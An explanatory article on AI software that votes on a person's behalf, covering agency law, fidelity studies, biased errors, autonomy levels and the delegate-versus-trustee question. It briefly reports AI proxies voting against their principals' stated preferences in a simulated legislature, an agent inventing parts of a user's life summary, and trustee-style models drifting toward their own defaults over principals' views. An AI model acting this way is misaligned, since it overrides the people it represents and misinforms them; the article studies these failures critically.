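# When an AI votes for a person: autonomy, legal status and responsibility

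## What does it mean for an AI to vote for a person?

An AI proxy is software that chooses or casts a vote on behalf of a particular person, the principal. It might vote an investor's shares at a company's annual meeting, vote on a spending proposal in an online community or, if a country allowed it, vote in a parliamentary election. Companies and associations already use the word "proxy" for a person appointed by a member to vote in the member's place. Calling software a proxy does not give it the same legal standing as that person.

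Some related uses of AI fall outside the definition. A voting-advice website suggests a candidate, but the visitor still chooses. Mediation software such as the Habermas Machine drafts statements that a group might agree on, but its members take part themselves. Some researchers simulate whole populations to see how opinion might change, and the people they simulate have no say in what their simulated versions do. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these uses from an arrangement in which a person supplies their views, software takes part while the person is away, and the person can inspect and correct what it did. Most of the AI proxies that people have begun to try work this way, though they differ widely in how much the software decides without consulting the person.

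### From prediction to delegation

The idea of an AI that votes for a person goes back at least to January 2018, when César Hidalgo came up with the proposal he describes in *Augmented Democracy*. Each citizen would have a "digital twin", a model that predicts how they would vote on each bill before parliament, based on questionnaires, their reading and buying habits, and their own corrections. Hidalgo thought direct democracy had failed more from a lack of attention than from a lack of technology. Chile's Senador Virtual, a website where the public could vote on senate bills, had run for over a decade and still drew only a few thousand votes per bill. Hidalgo wanted the predictions to stay unofficial and non-binding, thought the software of the day wasn't good enough for the task, and guessed that the idea might seem obvious to young adults in thirty or forty years.

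Language models brought voting by AI closer to practice. In *One Person, One Bot*, Lavi (2025) proposed giving every citizen an AI delegate that reads and votes on each legislative proposal. The citizen would decide how much freedom to give the delegate and when to step in. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) applied the idea to companies. Trials followed in 2026 in a Stanford class, described in *Training AI to Govern for Us*; at a month-long gathering in California, whose organisers, Edge Esmeralda (2026), promised every attendee a personal AI agent; and on Habermolt, a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users. By November, *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) was testing agents that interview people or invented personas and then draft a policy together in their place.

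### A vote is not a purchase

Much legal writing about AI agents focuses on shopping. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, cite a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees. The loss was small, it fell on the user who had sent the bot, and money could repair it. The law has a simple remedy when a human agent overspends. An agent who is told to spend at most $100 on a courier but spends $150 without authority must pay the $50 difference.

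A vote contributes to a collective decision, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* defines as one made for a group and meant to bind all its members. The group can be a family, a voluntary organisation, a firm or a state.

A hypothetical housing association with 1,000 members is voting on a levy to pay for repairs, which needs more than half of the votes cast. 520 members favour the levy and 480 oppose it. Ana opposes it, but her AI proxy votes yes. If everyone else votes as they wish, the count is 521 to 479 instead of 520 to 480. The levy passes either way, and all 1,000 members, including Ana, have to pay it. A seller who deals with a shopping bot has at least chosen to deal, whereas Ana's neighbours are bound by a result that includes her software's vote, though they did not choose the software and may not know that she uses it.

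In this case the error changed nothing, which is typical of single votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Rationality of Voting* (2016) gives the standard formula for what a vote is worth to someone who cares only about the result:

U = p × (V₁ − V₂) − C

Here p is the chance that the vote breaks a tie, V₁ − V₂ is the difference in value between the preferred outcome and the alternative, and C is the cost of voting, mostly time. Estimates of p vary widely. In models that treat each voter as a weighted coin, p is vanishingly small as soon as one side has a lead. An estimate based on past American presidential elections puts it at around 1 in 10 million in very close states. The most optimistic view is that p is at least one divided by the number of voters. *A new argument for estimating the probability* (2024) reports a similar argument by the philosopher Toby Ord,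 which applies only to elections that are not foregone conclusions.

In a group of 1,000, the chance that Ana's vote decides the levy depends heavily on how close the contest is. Her vote is decisive only if exactly 500 of the other 999 members vote yes. Under the coin model, this happens about once in 85 such votes if each of them independently has a 52 per cent chance of voting yes, and about once in 23 billion if that chance is 60 per cent.

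An AI proxy brings C close to zero and leaves p unchanged, which is much of its appeal. Levine (2026) points out in *The AI Will Vote the Shares* that the owner of a diversified portfolio faces hundreds of votes a year, almost none of which matter to the owner economically, and that the owner's vote is very unlikely to matter to any of the companies. But a low p also weakens the reason to supervise the software, because checking it takes time and changes the result only when the vote would have been decisive. Low and Duys observed on their own platform, described in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, that when little is at stake in a deliberation, nobody bothers to check whether the agent represented them correctly.

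Although one vote rarely matters, many proxies making the same mistake can also change the result. Suppose that Ana's proxy had voted correctly but that twenty other proxies, which could all have come from a single company, had voted no for members who favour the levy. The count would have been 500 to 500, and the levy would have failed for lack of a majority.

Mistaken votes are also hard to undo, and often hard to notice. The price of the eggs showed up on a bill, but in a secret ballot the association publishes only a total, so Ana may never learn how her proxy voted, and nobody can find her ballot to correct it. Shopping differs only in degree, since purchases can hide errors too. Riedl and Desai imagine a bot that pays $450 for an item it could have had for $425, because the company behind the bot has a deal with the seller, and the buyer never learns of the cheaper offer. Group decisions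 don't always have to be final, either. On Habermolt a user can edit what the agent contributed at any time, and the platform then works out the group's position again. That is practical as long as nobody has signed a contract or started work based on the result, so the housing association could not do it once builders had started on the roof.

### Two meanings of "agent"

Companies market software of this kind as "AI agents", a label that makes it easy to confuse two senses of "agent". Desai and Riedl (2026) distinguish them in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*. In computer science, an agent is a tool, a program that takes in information about its surroundings and acts to achieve an objective somebody has set. In law, an agent extends the principal's legal personality, so the agent's actions can change the principal's rights and duties.

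A legal agent is a person or organisation with authority in law to act for somebody else. Desai and Riedl take their definition from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American common law. The relationship arises when one person shows assent to another acting on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents. Software cannot consent, and it has nothing to lose. A human agent who exceeds their authority may forfeit pay or become personally liable for the deal, and the law relies partly on those threats to keep agents within their authority.

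*Agents Aren't Agents* adds the practical difficulty that more than one party directs the software. One firm may train the model, another host it and a third build it into an app, each adding instructions before the user types anything. When the developer's instructions conflict with the user's, the developer's generally override them for reasons of safety and security. The paper concludes that only the company offering the service could plausibly be the legal agent. Whether software can bind its user by some other legal route is a separate question that depends on the rules of legal agency.

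### The parties to a delegated vote

Ana is the principal. The provider is the company or group that builds or runs her AI proxy. It may be several firms, for the reasons just given, or partly Ana herself, since Habermolt lets its users connect an agent that they run on their own account. Providers can have an interest in the outcome. If the company behind Ana's app also sells advertising to roofing contractors, she has reason to wonder whether that influenced her proxy's yes vote.

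The voting body is the group that makes the decision, in this case the housing association. It helps to keep the body as a whole separate from whoever counts the votes, which may be the secretary in an association or an official in a public election. In a decentralised autonomous organisation, a group that runs itself through blockchain software, a program can count the votes and carry out the result without human involvement.

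The vote counter receives a yes from Ana's account, which looks the same whether it came from Ana, her son or her software while she slept. Agency law has long dealt with sellers who do not know that a buyer is acting for someone else, the principal. In Ana's case, the vote counter knows that she is the principal but may not know that anyone or anything else was involved.

Ana's mandate to her proxy is what she has authorised it to do, on which matters and for how long. A mandate can rest on a standing instruction, such as "vote against any new charge", which applies until she changes or withdraws it. It can also require her approval of each vote before it goes in. A mandate is different from fidelity, which is how often the proxy votes as Ana would have voted. Low and Duys concede that knowing a person's preferences falls well short of having that person's authority to act. Even a program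 that predicted Ana's opinions perfectly would still need her permission to vote. A proxy that had her full permission could still misjudge her view, though it might be right that the roof needs repairing.

### Four questions about one vote

Members who learn that software cast Ana's vote are likely to ask whether the vote "counts". That covers at least four different questions, and answering one does not settle the others.

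Whether the vote is valid depends on the association's rules. They determine whether Ana was entitled to vote, whether the ballot arrived in time and in a permitted form, and whether software could submit it. The secretary may be able to check all of this without knowing what Ana wanted.

Attribution is the legal step of treating something that software did as the act of a person. The vote might be attributed to Ana, to the provider, or conceivably to nobody. If Ana sees the yes vote afterwards and accepts it, her acceptance is called ratification, and it may change the attribution. Attribution is separate from validity. If Ana had filled in the form herself and posted it a day late, the vote would have been entirely her own but invalid. A ballot cast by a thief using her password would have looked regular, but it would not have been her act.

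A faulty vote does not necessarily invalidate the group's decision. The levy passes whether Ana's vote is struck out (520 to 479) or corrected (520 to 480). A decision can also be invalid when all 1,000 votes are faultless, if the committee failed to give proper notice of the ballot. The hard cases are those where the errors exceed the margin, as with the twenty proxies that voted no. Even then, there is a case for leaving the result alone if the association followed its rules and people have acted on the announcement.

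In the original case, Ana owes the same levy whichever way her proxy votes, so it is hard to say what she has lost, apart from having her name behind something she opposed. In the version with twenty mistaken votes, the levy fails, the roof goes unrepaired, and rain ruins the top-floor flats. The owners of those flats might hold the twenty members responsible, or the provider, or the association for accepting votes from software. They might argue that one of these parties is legally liable, meaning that it has a duty to pay compensation, or that it is to blame, and either can be true without the other. The twenty members could reply that they wanted the levy, the provider that it intended no harm, and the association that it counted the votes it received. If all three replies are good, there is a responsibility gap, meaning that damage has been done but nobody seems to meet the usual conditions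 for being responsible for it.

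## How faithfully do AI proxies vote, and do their errors cancel out?

Measuring a proxy's fidelity requires knowing how the principal would have voted without it. *Training AI to Govern for Us* describes a 2026 test with thirty undergraduates in a Stanford business school class. Before class, the students voted yes or no on ten real shareholder proposals, without knowing that their answers would later serve as a test. In class, each student talked to an AI agent about their views, and the system copied the student's words verbatim into the agent's instructions. The agents then voted on the same proposals.

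On average, the agents matched their students 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for coin flips. They ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so a stronger one might have done better.

Two agents matched their students on all ten proposals. The class put the odds of this happening by coin-flipping at about 1 in 4,600, but that figure is for 22 agents. There were thirty, which makes the odds about 1 in 2,450. Coin-flipping is also a poor comparison for judging whether those two students had found a better way to instruct an agent. If all thirty agents had the same 62 per cent chance of matching on each proposal, about one class in 38 would see two or more perfect scores.

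One of the two students answered about twenty questions, noticed that the agent kept returning to topics she had already covered, and asked it for ten questions that she would find very hard. The other answered only a handful and told the agent to argue with him. Both made the agent test their views where it was least sure of them. This may well have helped, but the class would have to repeat the test to know.

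Some students also realized that they did not know what they thought about an issue until the agent suggested a principle that sounded right. If they had voted on the ten proposals again, some would probably have changed some of their answers, and a proxy could hardly match their votes more consistently than they would themselves.

### Higher scores on easier votes

Newer studies report higher figures, mostly for easier tasks. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, predict how thousands of Americans voted in the presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020. The models received six facts about each voter: race, gender, age, education, ideology and attention to politics. For the 5,141 voters in the 2020 sample, both models were right about 85 per cent of the time. They had no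 interviews to draw on, but the task was easier because there were only two candidates and an American's stated ideology is a strong clue to which one they chose.

*Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) found almost the same match, 84.5 per cent, for the same three elections with older models. Newer and larger models have therefore made little difference here, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did no better on the 2020 election than the much smaller Llama. The six facts given to the models may be what limits accuracy, because they don't explain why one 45-year-old liberal voted differently from another.

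Scores fall sharply when the ballot gets more complicated. Majumdar and colleagues also tested the older models on a vote in the Swiss town of Aarau, where residents chose among many local projects competing for a public budget. They compared each AI ballot with the resident's own, two projects at a time. The ballots agreed on 28 per cent of these comparisons for a practice vote in a survey, and on less than 6 per cent for the real vote.

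A proxy should at least do better than a simple guess from party loyalty, and some evidence suggests it can. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) reports a test of personal "digital twins" of the kind Hidalgo had proposed, using data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers chose between pairs of policies drawn from 67 in the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro. Six language models, trained further on some of these choices, then predicted the rest. They tended to be more accurate than a rule that always picks the policy of the candidate on the volunteer's side of politics. So the models had learned some of the ways in which people depart from their own camp, as a personal proxy would have to.

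*AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, September 2026) reports on a study in which digital twins still failed to reproduce the views of the people they were modelled on. Institutions may be easier to imitate. *I Built Myself an AI Delegate* describes an AI adviser that agreed with ISS, a firm that advises large investors on how to vote, on over 90 per cent of 35 shareholder proposals. However, ISS publishes its voting guidelines, which few individuals do. Agreement also depended heavily on the prompt, and small changes in wording could reduce it.

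### Proxies that deal with one another

A proxy with accurate information about its principal's opinions may still represent that person badly when it has to bargain. The week after the first test, the Stanford class put its agents into a simulated legislature to vote on the three shareholder proposals that had divided the students most. Each agent had 100 tokens to buy other agents' votes and could sell its own. Deals were binding, and the students could watch but not redirect or veto anything.

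One agent voted against all of its student's preferences and gave no clear reason. Another changed sides on the proposal its student cared about most. The student wondered whether she had told it what she believed but not how strongly. Many agents also spent tokens bribing others that were already voting their way.

A vote against a principal's opinion can still serve what the principal wants. One agent sold its vote on the proposal its student cared about least, then spent the tokens on the other two. The student said this part of the exercise best matched what he wanted. The sale would count as an error in a fidelity score based only on matching votes.

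When proxies bargain, their influence also depends on their manner. In the experiments of *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, agents reliably moved a draft policy towards the preferences of the person or persona they represented, but those instructed to be more verbose or less cooperative had more influence. Two people with equally faithful proxies could therefore have unequal influence. Most of the 746 participants in the main study would rather have joined the discussion themselves, but they preferred the agents to giving their views to a single AI model. The agents closed 68 per cent of the gap in reported satisfaction between using a single model and joining the discussion directly.

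At the Edge Esmeralda gathering in June 2026, AI proxies allocated a community fund of $10,000. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* describes 239 personal agents, through which residents created 82 "Sims", AI personas that each had a written constitution, a set of values and a style of speech. The Sims assessed 35 proposals and allocated the money in ten rounds of $1,000. In each round, every participating Sim estimated how much good each additional sum would do for each proposal, and a program combined the estimates into an allocation. The money went to 3D-printer filament, a sauna, a trauma-imaging study and a bucket hat made from recycled fishing nets, among other things.

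The principals did not confirm the allocation before it went into the public ledger. The organisers published a few remarks but no comparison with what the residents would have chosen. One owner thought that their Sim "did vote pretty much how I would have". Another was fond of theirs but corrected one of its votes. Elsewhere in the village, an agent gave an early tester a partly made-up summary of the tester's own life. The trial showed that software can divide a fund on behalf of dozens of people, but it provided very little evidence of how faithfully the software did so.

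### Few people come back to correct their proxy

People could make up for some of their AI proxies' lack of fidelity by correcting them, and the public website Habermolt makes this easy. An agent on the site interviews its user and keeps notes. At intervals the user sets, it looks through the open deliberations, joins those it thinks its notes cover well enough, and writes a short opinion on the user's behalf. Agents can also propose statements for the whole group to adopt, and every agent ranks all of them.

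The site picks the winner by the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time. A statement that beats each of the others wins. Sometimes the results form a circle, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. With three statements, the method in effect ignores the narrowest of these victories.

Users can edit their agent's notes and contributions, and a weekly email alerts each user to something the agent did that may have misrepresented them. Yet Low and colleagues found that only 8 of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion on the site had ever revised one. Some of the others may have been content, and some may never have looked. There is no way to distinguish these groups on the site, so the low number of corrections is not evidence that the agents represented their users faithfully.

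Correcting an agent's notes affects only what it writes from then on. If the agent misunderstood its user's view of nuclear power, for example, it may already have repeated the mistake in a dozen deliberations, and the user has to find and change each old opinion by hand.

### Absent voters and reticent ones

A proxy need not be very accurate to be of use to someone who would otherwise not vote at all. Shah, Abels and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout*, tested this in a computer simulation. Twenty simulated voters, 14 in a majority group and 6 in a minority, chose among five options in each of 50 rounds. Every option had five features, such as cost or feasibility. A voter approved of an option if

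w · x + ε > τ

Here x is the list of the option's features, and w is the weight the voter gives each one. The option's weighted total is w · x, ε is a little random noise, and τ is the voter's personal threshold. When a voter was absent, an "artificial delegate" estimated w and τ from that voter's past approvals and voted accordingly.

The simulation used voting rules designed to be fair over a long series of decisions, for instance by giving more weight to people who have often lost. Under most of these rules, absences made influence less equal and lengthened the streaks of rounds in which a voter got nothing they approved of. When delegates voted for absent voters, both measures stayed close to their full-turnout levels until voters missed more than half of the rounds, which left the delegates too few past votes to learn from.

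Predicting real people's votes would be harder. The simulated voters decided by weighted totals, as the delegates assumed, and their preferences never changed. Each delegate also learned from a single voter's record, so nothing in the design would have led them all to make the same mistake.

A model by Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, has such a common source of error. Two people each have an AI proxy and decide how much to tell it. They never lie to it, but explaining themselves takes effort, so they hold things back. The proxy fills the gap with a default, its assumption about people in general. The position that it takes is, on average,

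θ′ = λθ + (1 − λ)μ

where θ is the person's true position on some scale, μ is the default, and λ runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the amount the person reveals. The group's decision is the average of the two proxies' positions. Each person wants a decision close to θ but also wants to save effort.

Nobody reveals everything in this model because it assumes that full disclosure would take infinite effort. Two people on opposite sides of the default reveal more than two people on the same side, because opponents have to stop each other from pulling the decision away, while people on the same side can leave some of the explaining to each other. The decision is never closer overall to the two people's preferences than if both had stated them directly. They may still be better off once effort is counted, if taking part in person requires enough of it.

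Suppose the default is 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and both people reveal enough to make λ one half. If both people stand at 80, their proxies each vote 65, and the group decides on 65 instead of 80. If one stands at 80 and the other at 20, the proxies vote 65 and 35, and the average is 50, the same as if the people had voted themselves. Each proxy is off by 15 points in both cases, but the errors cancel only in the second, where the two people disagree.

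### What the errors do to a close vote

The same thing can happen in a yes-or-no vote. In the housing association, 520 of the 1,000 members favour the repair levy, which needs more than 500 votes to pass. Suppose every member uses an AI proxy with the Stanford agents' average fidelity of 62 per cent, and the proxies err independently and are as likely to err for supporters as for opponents. About 322 of the supporters' proxies then vote yes, and so do about 182 of the opponents' proxies by mistake. The expected total is about 505 yes votes.

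For a group of N members, S of whom are in favour, and a fidelity of f, the expected number of yes votes is

N/2 + (2f − 1) × (S − N/2)

With f at 62 per cent, the factor 2f − 1 is 0.24, so the supporters' lead over the halfway mark shrinks from 20 votes to about 5. The total typically varies by chance by about 15 votes either way. The levy therefore fails almost 40 per cent of the time, although most members want it.

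Independent errors matter less as proxies improve and as groups grow. At 85 per cent fidelity, the levy fails about 12 per cent of the time. With 100,000 members divided in the same proportion, even proxies with 62 per cent fidelity get the result wrong less than once in a thousand votes, because the lead grows faster than the chance variation. The Aarau study gives some support to this hopeful case for AI proxies. Majumdar and colleagues found that the group results from AI ballots matched the real results much more closely than individual AI ballots matched the real ballots. The group results were closest under two rules that divide a budget in proportion to voters' preferences instead of funding the most popular projects.

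Errors that mostly favour one side can change the result. Suppose all the proxies run on one model, which interprets "levy" as a tax and is biased against taxes. The proxies wrongly vote no for 10 per cent of the supporters and yes for only 2 per cent of the opponents. The levy loses 52 votes and gains about 10, so its expected total is 478 and it almost certainly fails, even though the proxies are right for about 94 per cent of members, far more often than the Stanford agents were.

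| Errors | Fidelity | Expected yes votes | Chance that the levy fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, same rate on both sides | 62% | 505 | about 39% |
| Independent, same rate on both sides | 85% | 514 | about 12% |
| Independent, same rate on both sides | 94% | 518 | about 1% |
| 10% of supporters, 2% of opponents | 94% | 478 | over 99% |

High average fidelity thus does not protect the result when errors favour one side. If the model votes wrongly for 2 per cent of opponents, it needs to vote wrongly for only 5.7 per cent of supporters to bring the expected total down to 500, and its average fidelity is then still 96 per cent. A larger membership does not help, because the number of votes lost grows in proportion. The association most needs to know how the errors divide between the two sides, and a provider that advertises only an average leaves this out.

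### Do real errors lean one way?

In the 2020 sample of the American election data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got about 152 of every 1,000 votes wrong, but its total for each party was off by only 31 votes per 1,000. About 120 of the 152 errors therefore cancelled out. A net error of 31 votes against the levy would still defeat it, by reducing its 520 votes to 489.

Errors cancelled much less within particular groups. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* warned in 2025 that AI representatives might be less accurate for some groups than for others, and Qi and colleagues found large differences of this kind. For 2020, Claude underestimated men's support for the Democratic candidate by 10.6 points and overestimated women's by 3.5 points. In all three elections, it made the gap between men and women about three times too wide and underestimated Democratic support among voters with no more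 than a high school education. These errors partly cancel in a mixed electorate, but they would not in an association whose members are mostly men or mostly people who left education early.

Asking Claude more than once did not help. It gave the same answer in all five runs for over 99 per cent of voters, so a majority vote among the runs repeated its mistakes. An instruction not to under-represent the voter's racial or ethnic community increased Claude's largest error for any racial group in 2020 from about 12 points to 26, though that group had only 89 people. Leaving gender out of the voter's description reduced Claude's largest error for men and women by 42 per cent and barely reduced accuracy, but leaving out race increased the average error for racial groups by about 40 per cent.

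These models were guessing from a few facts, and a proxy that has interviewed its principal has more information. But errors can still lean one way when a model knows exactly where a person stands. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, gave Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 German voters on taxes, immigration and climate, along with how much each issue mattered to them, and asked it to recommend a party. For a slim majority, it chose a party closer to their views than the one they had voted for. But it recommended the far-right AfD about one and a half times as often as a standard matching formula did, and hardly ever recommended two smaller parties, Die Linke and the BSW. Gemini only gave advice, but if a proxy had cast those votes unasked, it could have served most people well individually while giving the AfD seats that their views did not warrant.

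Using models from several providers does not always cancel out errors, because models trained separately may still read the same websites. In an experiment during Japan's general election of February 2026, five models from three companies overwhelmingly steered voters with left-leaning views towards the Japanese Communist Party. According to Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026), the researchers traced this to the sources the models could access.

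Habermolt's agents show a similar convergence. Low and colleagues scored how similar the opinions within a deliberation were, with higher scores for closer texts. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone averaged 0.745. Those written after an interview on the topic averaged 0.649, though there were only 33 of them. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 agents working from their notes began their opinions with the same words. Longer notes did not make an agent's opinions more distinctive. Opinions from agents that users connected themselves, which presumably ran on a wider range of models, were about as similar, averaging 0.747.

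## How much should an AI proxy decide without asking?

Habermolt's agents wrote more distinctive opinions after an interview, so a proxy that asks more often may represent its principal better. But each question takes some of the time the proxy was meant to save. Ana could let her proxy do anything from explaining the repair levy to trading her vote for a neighbour's.

| What the proxy does | What Ana still decides | What can go wrong |
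|---|---|---|
| Explains the levy | How to vote | The explanation omits or slants something |
| Recommends a vote | Whether to follow the advice | The advice leans the same way for many members |
| Prepares a vote for her approval | Whether the vote goes in | She approves it without reading it |
| Votes unless she stops it in time | Whether to step in | She misses the message |
| Applies a standing instruction | The instruction, in advance | The instruction fits the case badly |
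| Uses its own judgment | Which matters to hand over | Its judgment replaces hers |
| Bargains and trades votes | The aims and limits of any deal | It gives away something she cares about |

Even an explanation can influence a vote. Low and Duys give the example of a ban on social media for children under 15. A parent leans towards the ban if the agent asks about children's mental health online, but against it if the agent asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

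Requiring Ana's approval for a vote and letting her veto it have different results when she does nothing. If she spends the week in hospital, a proxy that needs her approval casts no vote, while one that only gives her a chance to object votes anyway. VentureBeat describes an older ten-level scale of automation that puts this kind of veto at level 6, lower than systems that tell the human only if they "decide" to.

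When Ana gives a standing instruction, she decides before seeing the proposals it will cover. "Vote against any new charge" could lead her proxy to oppose a levy that replaces a larger annual fee. *Training AI to Govern for Us* describes a class in which one student answered only five questions, but each time gave his agent a general rule, the evidence it should use and the exceptions. Another student asked his agent what it had assumed about him and how it would vote on matters he hadn't mentioned. The reply showed that it had drawn narrow conclusions from a narrow set of questions. Ana could ask her proxy the same questions before letting it use its own judgment.

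Bargaining is hard to supervise because software does it so fast. At Edge Esmeralda, agents also negotiated introductions between residents. Cosmos Institute reports that the agents' successful negotiations took a median of 4.9 seconds, while the people took a median of 20 hours to both agree to meet. If Ana had to approve every offer, other proxies could complete their deals before she replied, so she would probably have to set limits beforehand. About twenty residents wrote such policies for their agents without prompting from the organisers.

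### How autonomous is a voting proxy?

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks agents by how far their developers let them work without the user. The paper describes five roles for the user. An operator plans the work and asks the agent for help, while a collaborator shares the work and can take over any part of it. A consultant gives feedback while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential, and an observer can only read its logs and switch it off.

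Ana is an operator when her proxy explains or recommends, an approver when it prepares a vote for her to approve, and an observer when it applies a standing instruction or uses its own judgment without consulting her. A program that votes no on every motion containing the word "levy" is therefore at the same level as one that weighs each motion, because the scale measures the user's involvement at the time, not how much the software decides. An observer's off-switch is also less useful in voting than in longer tasks, because it can't undo a vote already cast.

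Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from how capable an agent is and what actions it can take. A very capable proxy can still ask before every vote. Letting Ana's proxy bargain gives it more possible actions but needn't reduce her involvement, because it could look for trades and ask her to approve each one, though this would be slow.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the risks to people grow as users give up control. They define fully autonomous systems as those that can write and run their own code beyond constraints set in advance. A voting proxy doesn't need this ability. A provider could restrict it to reading proposals, messaging its principal and submitting a yes, a no or an abstention. Even if the proxy then chose every vote by its own judgment, it would not be fully autonomous by their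 definition.

Their broader warning does apply to voting proxies, including their point that people are more likely to wrongly trust a system that is usually right. But they base it on a review of products and earlier research, and don't measure how much harm each level of autonomy causes. Feng and colleagues note that a user who doesn't understand the material can also make the result worse by intervening.

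A user can give a shopping agent more autonomy by capping the possible loss. Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, gives the example of an agent that renews subscriptions within a spending limit. Ana could similarly let her proxy vote without asking on motions that would cost her less than $50. This would limit her own loss, but not the losses her neighbours might face from a wrong vote.

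### Delegate or trustee?

In 1774 Edmund Burke, who had just won a seat in the British parliament, told the voters of Bristol that he owed them his judgment as well as his work. A representative, he said, "betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion". One of his reasons was that members of parliament hear the debate before they decide, while voters who issue instructions decide without hearing it. Political theorists call a representative who uses his or her own judgment a trustee, and one who follows instructions a delegate. Bristol's voters could still vote Burke out, and he gave up his campaign there in 1780 after his support for Irish trade and Catholic relief had made him unpopular.

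Hanna Pitkin argued in *The Concept of Representation* (1967) that representatives need some independence but can't be persistently at odds with the people they represent. When representatives go against those people's wishes, they need a good reason, based on those people's interests, and must be able to give it. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* similarly proposes that the software notify shareholders of each vote and the reasoning behind it, so that they can correct it. However, a language model can produce a plausible reason for almost any vote, and that reason may have little to do with how the model chose.

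Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, had four language models play both roles for 100 invented Americans. As delegates, the models predicted how each person would vote. As trustees, they estimated how well the person would fare after a yes and after a no, with a score from 0 to 100 for each of six successive five-year periods. The scores for each option were then combined as

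U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

Here u₀ is the score for the first five years, u₅ is the score for the last five, and α is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much the future counts. The trustee votes for the option with the higher total. A simpler version weighed one short-term score against one long-term score.

Suppose the levy would leave Ana short of money for five years and better off afterwards. A yes vote scores 40 in the first period and 60 in each later one, while a no vote scores 60 in the first and 50 in each later one. With α at 0.5, the trustee votes no, because no totals 108 and yes totals 98. With α at 0.9, it votes yes, because yes totals 261 and no totals 244. Only α differs between the two cases, so whoever sets it in effect chooses Ana's vote.

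When the trustees gave most weight to the long term, three of the four models voted with expert opinion more often on five subjects where experts largely agree, such as vaccination. Average support for restricting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75 per cent to nearly 100. On contested questions, the trustees moved towards the model's default, the vote it gave when it wasn't representing a particular voter. The share of votes that matched this default rose from 19 per cent to nearly 62 among Republican profiles, but fell slightly, from 92 per cent to 86, among Democratic ones.

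Fulay and colleagues see a trade-off between better-informed votes and bias. But the models' defaults agreed with the experts on all five subjects, so drift towards the default could alone explain both the better-informed votes and the bias. The voters were also invented, so the experiment can't show whether real people would have wanted a trustee.

A trustee is easier to justify when the principal has already said what counts as success. Bakker, Couvert and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Proxy Advisor*, found that shareholder votes in line with an AI's recommendations led to higher returns and better long-term company performance. An investor who cares only about returns might sensibly tell a proxy to follow such advice. Members of Ana's association have no comparable measure of success for the levy, because they disagree about who should pay and how much a sound roof is worth.

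### Voting as Ana would "if better informed"

Some proposals would have the proxy follow the principal's values even when those values conflict with the principal's current opinion. The abstract of *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, reproduced by The Living Library, suggests that models could predict how investors would vote with "significantly more time, knowledge, and resources". Fulay and colleagues point to a more ambitious idea, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 "extrapolated volition", in which an AI would act on the values people would hold if they were better informed and more rational and had more time to think.

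Whether such a vote would be faithful to Ana depends on why she opposes the levy. If she thinks the roof is sound and a surveyor has just found it rotten, she may well want a yes vote. If she thinks the owners of the top-floor flats should pay, the survey gives her no reason to change her mind.

The proxy can find out by sending Ana the survey and asking her. If it doesn't ask, the provider has no actual vote to compare with its prediction, and it could defend almost any departure from her opinion by claiming she would have chosen it had she known more. The possibility that better information would change her mind is therefore mostly a reason to inform her. It supports overriding her opinion only if she has agreed to this in advance and the proxy can't reach her in time.

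### When should the proxy ask?

In AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose that a proxy should act alone when the principal's past behaviour makes their position clear and ask when it is unsure. Each principal would choose how readily it asks. A simple way to put this into numbers is to ask when

(1 − p) × L > c

Here p is the chance that the vote matches the principal's view, L is the loss from a wrong vote, and c is the burden of interrupting the principal. The left side is the average loss from voting without asking.

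Suppose Ana would give up 20 minutes to avoid a wrong vote (L = 20) and needs 2 minutes to answer a question (c = 2). Her proxy should then ask whenever p is below 0.9. At the Stanford agents' average fidelity of 62 per cent, her expected loss if it voted alone would be equivalent to 7.6 minutes, more than the 2 minutes needed to answer, so it should ask. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has argued similarly that AI agents in general should refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to a person.

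The rule works only if p is well calibrated, meaning that about 90 per cent of the votes the proxy rates at 0.9 match. If the proxy puts p at 0.95 when the true figure is 0.8, it votes without asking and Ana loses 4 minutes on average instead of 2. Running the model several times and counting how often its answers agree won't give a reliable p, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time, as Claude usually did in the American election test.

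Schneier and Sanders suggest that the proxy could guess its principal's answers to real or invented questions and then check its guesses. This would help, but a short test can make a poor proxy look good. A proxy that is right 80 per cent of the time will get at least 18 out of 20 questions right in about one test in five. A good record on roof repairs is also weak evidence of how well the proxy would do on parking.

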